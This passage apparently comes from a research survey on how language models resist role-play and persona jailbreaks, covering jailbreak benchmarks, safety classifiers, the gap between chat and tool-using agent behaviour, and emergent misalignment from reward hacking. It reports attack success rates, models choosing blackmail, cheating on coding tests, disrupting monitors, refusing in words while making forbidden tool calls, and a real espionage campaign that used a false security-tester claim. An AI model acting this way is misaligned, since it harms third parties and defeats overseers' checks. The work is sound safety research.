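Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training on examples sensible for a narrow weakness, such as a specific jailbreak. They recommend training on reasons when a failure is a symptom of something broader. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The two models differed in other ways too. Following this advice, a developer would use examples to block a well-known persona template and reasons to prepare a model for personas that nobody has written yet.

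### What the companies want from their models

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Both documents describe intended behavior. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A rule in the Model Spec therefore isn't evidence of what a model does.

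Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue. This difference suggests that in role-play, a model trained on rules might fail to recognise that a rule still applies inside the story, while a model trained on character might fail to keep its values when speaking as somebody else.

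OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A persona is an instruction from a developer or user, so it should be able to change the model's voice and manner without lifting any limit that OpenAI has set. The revision dropped most of the detailed style rules and gives users' preferences more weight, which should make harmless personas easier to request. Mowshowitz found the absolute prohibitions unchanged.

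Under the new text, the model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task seems to be part of a simulation or test. This rule would stop an agent from doing damage on the belief that the situation was imaginary. It applies less clearly to a chatbot writing a scene, where the only effect is what a reader could do with the text.

OpenAI's announcement of the changes, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that the rules are organized around values because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. This is close to what Anthropic tested, but so far it is only a research plan.

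### When users argue with the principles

A model that responds to reasons may also respond to bad ones. A user can accept a rule but argue that its purpose doesn't apply here, or can misstate the rule itself. Refusals learned from examples are harder to argue with, though they can fail on unfamiliar prompts. The o1 models show that the worry about bad reasons is realistic, since their own reasoning supplied an excuse for answering questions about the past.

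One defense is to set some limits that users can't argue the model out of. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wants its models to follow the chain of command, even when some people would disagree with the result, rather than pursue the good of humanity independently. Under this design, persuading the model that a harmful answer would do good doesn't give a user the authority to get it. The user could still claim to have that authority, so the model also has to judge who is really giving the instruction.

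A developer can also include misleading justifications in the training data. Anthropic did something like this in the reinforcement learning experiments that Kutasov and colleagues describe. It kept the harmful user requests the same but made the system prompts more varied, and some of the new prompts described a situation where helping would be acceptable. It also added descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Scores on the dilemmas improved slightly but significantly faster than with the original prompts. This is only indirect evidence for the defense, because the experiment changed the system prompts and the tools together, and the dilemmas didn't test whether the model could see through a false justification.

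Good examples of hard cases may matter as much as good rules. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Model Spec's new examples, several considerations support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. Such conflicts are common in role-play.

Researchers could test the objection directly by training one copy of a model on refusals alone and another on refusals with reasons. They would then give both copies harmful requests that falsely appeal to a principle and harmless requests that truthfully appeal to one. If the copy trained on reasons complied with more of the harmful requests, then learning the reasons would have created a new weakness.

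## How frontier models stood up to role-play in 2026

Role-play attacks still worked in 2026, but their success depended heavily on the model. In a benchmark of eight open-weight models, role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time on average, more than any other type. In a test of Claude models, fixed templates, including a well-known persona, worked less than 0.2% of the time, while attacks that adapted to the model's answers worked up to 9% of the time.

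Neither test compares a model before and after preference training. Companies also run classifiers and monitoring alongside their deployed models, so a model may look resistant to role-play because another system blocked its answer.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The industry consortium MLCommons released its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested three smaller models (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five larger ones (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Each model received 264 plain harmful requests, 24 on each of 11 topics, and then the same requests rewritten with 11 known attacks, each as a single message.

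The researchers grouped the attacks by how they work. One category covers role-play and templates, and another, wrappers and schemas, puts the request inside a structured format. Others encode the request, try to override the model's rules directly, or alter the wording.

A judge made up of several AI models scored every answer on two scales. An answer was unsafe if it gave usable help with the harm, or if it endorsed the harm or fulfilled the request as a routine task. For most topics, a story that described the harm without endorsing it could count as safe. This scoring suits role-play better than counting refusals does, though the judge might still mark a villain's empty boasting as endorsement.

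| Requests | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Plain | 11.1% |
| All attacks together | 18.7% |
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% |
| Wrappers and schemas | 32.8% |
| Encodings, direct overrides and altered wording | 12.0% to 14.9% |

Role-play and templates raised the unsafe rate by about 25 percentage points over plain requests, while encodings, direct overrides and altered wording raised it by only 1 to 4 points. Some encoded requests may have failed because the model couldn't decode them, as happened with GPT-3.5 in 2023. Role-play prompts are easier for a model to follow, so they are less likely to fail for that reason.

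The 35.7% figure is for strong versions of these attacks. Maple and colleagues tried several settings for each attack on three models and kept the settings that worked best. The benchmark also includes one of those models, Qwen 2.5 7B, so its results may look worse than they should. With only 11 attacks in total, most categories can contain only one or two, and a different choice of template could have changed the role-play score considerably. The published figures also don't separate personas from other templates.

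### An unreliable judge

Maple and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 859 answers. It labeled 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, so nobody can use them to correct its scores. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% even if every answer were safe, yet the reported rate was 11.1% for plain requests and 35.7% for role-play. The benchmark probably contained a larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the 859 answers did.

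The judge's errors may also favour some attacks over others. The researchers note that narrative and other unusual answers are harder for both people and automated judges to assess. If the judge flagged harmless in-character replies more often than harmless replies to other attacks, part of role-play's measured lead over encodings is an error. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole lead of more than 20 points, but its exact size is uncertain.

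### The topics that lost most, and one that gained

The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap, which is the rate of unsafe answers under attack minus the rate for plain requests. It resembles the framing gap, but it counts unsafe answers instead of missing refusals and combines all the attacks.

| Topic | Plain | Under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
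| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All 11 topics | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |

Under attack, safety fell most on the topics that models handled most safely when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues explain that these topics had the most refusals for an attack to get around. Errors by the judge may also have contributed. If it wrongly flagged a similar share of attacked answers on every topic, the rates under attack would look more alike than they were.

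Sexual content was the only topic where attacks lowered the unsafe rate. The drop could easily be chance, because the unsafe rate for plain requests comes from 192 answers (24 requests to each of eight models), which gives the difference a margin of error of about 6 points. If the drop is real, some models may have recognised the attack and refused because of it, as Qwen 2.5 72B seems to have done with persona templates.

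Recognising the attack could also explain why three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The models may also have misunderstood the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. This doesn't show that the larger models resisted role-play, because most of the attacks weren't role-play, and a model could do better against the other attacks while doing worse against personas. Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by type of attack.

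The results also omit one category, "content framing and deception", because the judge couldn't score it properly. The name suggests it covers requests that misrepresent their purpose. If so, the results exclude some of the framings closest to hypotheticals and invented research projects.

### Three Claude models under four kinds of attack

Templates did far worse in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), first released in June 2026 and later revised. The study tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, found the answer harmful.

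| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over many prompts, guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated rewriting of one prompt | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The repeated-rewriting tests covered only some of the topics, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.

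Role-play appears in two of these rows. The last row combines six fixed methods, including a "Do Anything Now" persona. Each method was applied to all 7,826 requests, and Opus 4.8 gave 80 confirmed harmful answers across all six. Even if the persona had produced all 80, its success rate would have been 1.0%. The same calculation gives at most 0.2% for Fable 5.

The persuasion attack also uses role-play and hypotheticals, along with other tactics such as appeals to authority, but a language model writes a new version for each request. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 7.63% of these attempts, compared with 0.42% for Fable 5. A developer can evidently make a model resist well-known templates while leaving it vulnerable to new framings. The study gives no separate rate for role-play within the persuasion attack, so another tactic could have caused the increase.

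Models also differed in how often they replied. On the search and persuasion attacks combined, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 to 56.1% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. Among attempts that got a reply, search succeeded at similar rates, 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Persuasion rates still differed, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Not replying therefore explains most of Fable 5's advantage against search, but not its advantage against persuasion.

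The comparison between the two Fable models is weaker because a newer language model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success for both kinds of attack, whereas most of the increase was in persuasion. But a weak attacker can recover from bad attempts during a search and gets only one try with a single persuasive message, so the attacker's quality may matter more for persuasion. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this.

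Several differences could explain the gap between the 35.7% in the MLCommons benchmark and the fraction of a percent here. The models and templates differ, and MLCommons had picked its templates for their success. The MLCommons judge also tended to flag safe answers, while Franco's study counted a success only when at least four of its five judges agreed. Finally, the Fable models have safeguards that the open models may have lacked.

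### How classifiers change the result

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to trusted partners. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, classifiers screen the prompts sent to Fable 5, and a flagged prompt is either refused or handed to Opus 4.8. A tester who sends Fable 5 a role-play prompt can therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

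This may explain some of Franco's results. On cybersecurity requests, 9.24% of search and persuasion attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards are meant to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, apart from some changes to what they allow in security work. The low rates could come from those safeguards, training, or both.

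The increase in successful persuasion is harder to attribute to Fable's classifiers, because it was largest on topics outside their reported coverage. On economic crime, for example, success rose from 0.5% for Fable 5 to 15.7% for Fable 5.1. A change in the model itself is a likelier cause, unless the new attacker is responsible. But we can't tell from the study whether preference training, other training or a change in Anthropic's policies caused the increase.

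Anthropic had earlier measured how much classifiers can add to a model's defenses. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) put two classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One read the user's prompt, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that language models had written from a list of permitted and forbidden content.

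The main test used 5,681 attempts to get answers to ten questions about chemical weapons. The attempts combined published jailbreaks, new ones from Anthropic's testers, and disguises such as ciphers and translations. None used a method that had been used to disguise examples in the classifiers' training data. The researchers had also removed attempts that failed on a model without harmlessness training. Of the remaining attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude with only its ordinary safety training, and fewer than 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%.

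Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a share $f$ of attacks, and the classifiers miss a share $m$ of those. The share that reaches the user is

$$s = f\,m$$

With $f$ at 86% and $s$ at 5%, $m$ is about 6%. If further preference training doubled a model's failure rate under role-play from 10% to 20%, the visible rate with these classifiers would rise only from about 0.6% to 1.2%, which a tester could easily miss. A competitor's model that failed 5% of the time without classifiers would look much worse, even though its training had made it more resistant to role-play.

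The experiment doesn't give a rate for role-play alone, and $m$ could be different for role-play. The answer classifier has one advantage with fiction, because it can detect dangerous instructions whether or not the user's story was sincere.

Sharma and colleagues also measured how much harmlessness training contributed, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of the system for prize money. Their techniques included role-play. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model without harmlessness training and about 14% against one with it. Adding the classifier for prompts cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

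People wrote these prompts to get past the classifiers, often by rewording a question until it looked innocent, so a model trained to refuse obviously harmful requests had little reason to refuse them. The results therefore don't show that harmlessness training achieves almost nothing. The rewording also explains why even the model without that training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time.

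### What OpenAI's own tests measure

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests run without the model's classifiers, which show the effects of training more clearly. In the first test, attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. The second test used attackers that adapted over several turns, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

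Astra did better than earlier OpenAI models on both tests, which OpenAI attributes to new robustness training. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The fixed prompts favour the newer model. OpenAI had told the attackers to write prompts that defeated its past models, and says it therefore expected those models to score low. Suppose, for example, that an old and a new model each fail on a random 40% of prompts, independently of each other. A tester who keeps only the prompts that defeat the old model will record a 100% failure rate for it and 40% for the new one, although the two are equally easy to attack. The test with adaptive attackers is less subject to this bias, so it is better evidence that Astra improved.

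The jailbreak section groups the fixed prompts by subject and doesn't separate role-play from other framings. It also doesn't give results for plain versions of the same requests, so readers can't work out how much the framing changed the results. The description of the robustness training isn't detailed enough to show whether it included preference comparisons.

### The effort an attacker needs

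Some testers measure how long it takes to find a successful attack, which can show progress even when every model eventually fails. By late 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first with a publicly known method, and more than 7 hours to develop a new method for the second.

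Those attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a successful attack took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Someone who wants a persona to produce harassment may therefore face few safeguards beyond the model's own training, even when the same company guards heavily against biological misuse.

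More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. The UK AI Security Institute concludes that a company's investment in defences matters most. It links the increase in the time needed to find a jailbreak, from minutes to hours, to safety training, live monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so training alone can't explain the increase. In February 2026, the institute introduced an automated method that found universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems, which could reduce the human effort needed to find them.

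The cost of breaking a model's safeguards also varies between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four deployed systems under the same conditions, using requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Breaking the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost under $300 each, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. These results are for whole systems and don't show how well the models resist role-play in particular.

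### Why comparing companies doesn't measure preference training

None of these tests reports how many comparisons each company used in preference training, which answers the comparisons rewarded, which framings they covered or how long training lasted. A researcher would need all of this to relate the results to the amount of preference training. The number of comparisons alone could mislead, because rewarding helpfulness and rewarding safe answers can have opposite effects on resistance to role-play.

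Comparing open-weight models avoids some of the problems caused by hidden classifiers, but the models still differ in size, age, pretraining data and every later stage of training. In the MLCommons benchmark, the larger models were also mostly newer and came largely from different developers, so their small resilience gaps can't be attributed to any one of these factors.

Comparing two models from one company leaves fewer differences to account for. Fable 5.1 resists persuasion less than Fable 5, which shows that a newer model isn't always safer but doesn't show which part of its training changed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same model, so giving both the same role-play prompts in the restricted subjects would show how much the added safeguards contribute. To measure the effect of preference training, the company would have to run those prompts on its own checkpoints from before and after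 that stage, with the classifiers switched off. Outsiders can already make this before-and-after comparison with Ai2's published models.

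## Harmlessness learned in chat and tested in agent work

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by searching files, sending messages or running programs. Most safety training has taken place in chat, where models refuse only in text. If refusals weaken under personas because training covered few personas, they should also weaken when a model has tools. In two 2026 comparisons covering 19 models, every model refused fewer harmful requests with tools than without, and the drop ranged from 2 to 84 percentage points.

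Neither comparison varied the amount of preference training, so neither can show whether more of it would widen or narrow the difference. Agent work also poses a problem that fiction doesn't, because a user can lie about the real world and the model often can't check.

### A model that learned to cheat at coding

The best-known example of a model behaving well in chat but badly in agent work comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues published in November 2025. Their model learned reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) on coding problems from Anthropic's own training. It then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. RLHF on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in agent tasks. More varied safety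 training worked better, as did preventing the reward hacking or using inoculation prompting.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the first part of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute, using four open models and programming problems whose tests a model could fool in three ways. In one setting, the prompt described the tricks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the researchers left the tricks out of the prompt but first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents describing them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for passing the tests. All four models learned to cheat in the first setting, but only the two Olmo 3 models did in the second.

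The table shows how often those two models misbehaved in three of the tests that followed, with two runs of each.

| Model trained on the documents | Chat questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first run | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, second run | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, first run | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, second run | 2.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

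A tester who asked only the chat questions would have missed most of the problem. But Golechha and colleagues hadn't given these models any corrective training in chat after the cheating. When a model behaves well in chat and badly as an agent after RLHF, some of that difference may therefore have existed before RLHF.

Reward hacking doesn't explain all of the misbehavior either. A 7B model trained the same way but with the tricks disabled also drifted towards misalignment, and the documents alone raised the overall rate in two of the four models. The effect was inconsistent across models and tests, so results from the open models don't confirm how strong it was at Anthropic.

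### Repairing a model with chat data

*Conditional misalignment* directly tests whether training on harmless chats can repair a misaligned model. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and then trained it on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, it almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, when a system prompt asked for the answer in the form of Python code.

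A very small amount of misalignment remained, so the chat data had repaired most of the behavior on code-like prompts too. Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked much worse. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. These experiments used SFT, and the model only answered questions in a code-like format, so they show how such a gap can arise but not how large it would be in agent work.

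Anthropic found a similar gap in its released models. Kutasov and colleagues report that nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat without tools. In a fictional agent scenario, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs. To find out why, the researchers ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training on a smaller model, using mainly alignment data. As training continued, the smaller model's rate of bad actions as an agent fell slightly and then leveled off early.

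Chat data can still improve agent behavior if it teaches the right thing. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in ethical dilemmas after training on data that consisted entirely of conversations advising users. Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never chosen blackmail in the blackmail test, although Haiku 4.5 had been trained on similar scenarios. Anthropic later searched many other simulated jobs and still found concerning behavior in the models it tested.

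### The same request in chat and with tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) make the cleanest comparison of the two settings in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models the same harmful requests and changed the setup one step at a time. They first added a system prompt written for an agent, but no tools, then supplied tools but asked for a reply in words, and finally told the models to act. The table gives refusal rates.

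| Model | Chat | Agent wording only | Tools visible | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
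| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Agent wording alone made little consistent difference. Every model refused less often when it could see tools, and the instruction to act lowered refusals further. Refusal rates in chat predicted these results poorly. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B both refused about 94% of requests in chat, but when told to act, Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma refused 78.0%. The scoring method also changed, from an AI judge reading the answer to a check for the harmful tool call, but this is unlikely to explain drops as large as Llama's.

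The models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when tools were present, but the models needed a stronger harm signal to refuse. Role-play often has a similar effect.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, looked only at requests that a model had refused in chat. Across five open models, 10% to 52% of those requests led to an unsafe tool call once tools were available. Adding a jailbreak-style framing raised the rate in two models and left it unchanged or slightly lower in the other three, so tools made more difference than the framing. However, only the tool versions of the requests named the tools, which may explain part of the result. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut Gemma 3 27B's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3 14B's only from 63% to 39%.

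Recent commercial models lose less of their tendency to refuse harmful requests, at least when the tools are harmless. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful questions about images. The tools could only inspect the image, for instance by zooming in, so any harm was still in the written answer. With tools, failures to refuse rose in every model, by 5.7 points on average. The increase was 4.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 2.3 for GPT-5.4.

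Takehi and colleagues then replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image. The failure rate barely changed (34.0% with the real tool and 34.2% with the fake), so the new visual detail wasn't the cause. Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures in every model tested. This suggests that a series of tool results draws the model's attention away from the user's request, which is a different problem from missing safety data.

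The software around a model can matter far more than this average suggests. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that an automated attack succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-5.5 alone and 60% against the same model inside each of two chemistry agents.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

An agent can refuse a request in its final message and still have done something harmful. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in fields such as finance and law, and recorded both what the models wrote and which tools they called. Under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden tool call, compared with 7.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

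These figures need careful reading because Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, after all the tool calls. A model could look up private records and only then refuse to share them. That is still a failure if looking is forbidden, but a less serious one than sharing them.

Claude's lead also came mostly from using tools less. With a neutral system prompt, it avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. When runs with no tool calls are excluded, all six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24% of runs.

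### Preference training on agent tasks

Preference training can be applied to actions as well as answers. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models this way after they had already had safety training. The tasks used simulated tools, and most requests were legitimate but risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space. The models did poorly on safety at first because they tended to act immediately instead of finding out more.

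DPO on safer sequences of actions made the models much safer on tasks they hadn't seen. Plaut then trained them for helpfulness and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ means training for safety only, $H$ for helpfulness only, and $S,H$ for safety and then helpfulness. The result is 100% if helpfulness training removed none of the gain and 0% if it removed all of it. The average was 84%.

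This result looks better than Tülu 3's drop in persona refusals under DPO, and the preference data may explain the difference. Helpfulness and safety scores were almost unrelated in Plaut's data, so rewarding helpful actions did little to make the models less careful, whereas Tülu 3's judge could give refusals lower scores. Plaut's safer models were still generally less helpful, and the tasks didn't test personas.

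*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that safe behavior learned through reinforcement learning on agent tasks carried over to new tasks, wordings and levels of permission. Rule-breaking learned from badly designed rewards also carried over to new tasks. Both papers suggest that developers should include agent tasks in safety training.

### A false role in a real attack

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude to break into computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports about 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. The operators posed as security testers, which helped them get Claude to take part in attacks that its safety training should have made it refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, expanded its detection and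 improved its cyberattack classifiers.

Anthropic calls the deception "role-play", but its two accounts describe the role differently. In the full report, the operators claimed to work for security firms. In the shorter summary, they told Claude that it was an employee of one, so only the summary gives the model a persona. The important part of both accounts is the claim that the work was defensive, and a model can't tell whether that claim is true by recognizing role-play.

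### Fiction and false claims

A model can usually tell that a story is invented, but to respond safely it also has to judge whether its answer would help someone do harm outside the story. It can learn to make this judgment through training on requests framed as role-play or training in checking draft answers.

A false claim about the real world is different because an honest security tester and an attacker can send exactly the same messages. A model that sees only the messages has to treat both people alike. Suppose a share $p$ of the people who make a certain claim are honest, helping one of them does an amount of good $B$, and helping an attacker does an amount of harm $H$. Helping is worthwhile on average only if

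$$pB > (1-p)H$$

If helping a liar does ten times as much harm as helping an honest person does good, helping everyone who makes the claim does more good than harm only if more than 91% of them are honest. Refusal training can make a model more or less willing to help this group, but it can't separate the honest people from the liars. The share of honest people may also fall once attackers learn that the claim works.

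Refusal training is enough when no honest purpose would justify the help. In other cases, the developer needs information from outside the conversation, such as the user's verified identity or the account's activity elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, decided to offer Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. Training can help a little by teaching agents to look for proof of permission before they act, though an attacker may be able to forge that proof.

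Limits on a model's tools reduce the damage when it acts on a lie. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, software that blocked forbidden calls didn't detectably change how often models attempted them. But with a neutral system prompt, the software lowered the share of runs that exposed private data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

Tests of role-play often mix fiction with false claims. For instance, Giarrusso and colleagues' benign context framing usually depends on a false claim about research. A model could become much better at handling villains and stories but stay just as easy to deceive about who is asking, and a single "role-play" score would not show this.

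Tools also make fiction more dangerous, because an agent playing a character who steals a password may make a real tool call to do it. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, a prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play a character who ignored security rules. The model identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its reasoning and rejected the role, but it still tried to read four sets of secret credentials. It reasoned that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. The controls did stop it in that run, but the same test also had a setting with no controls.
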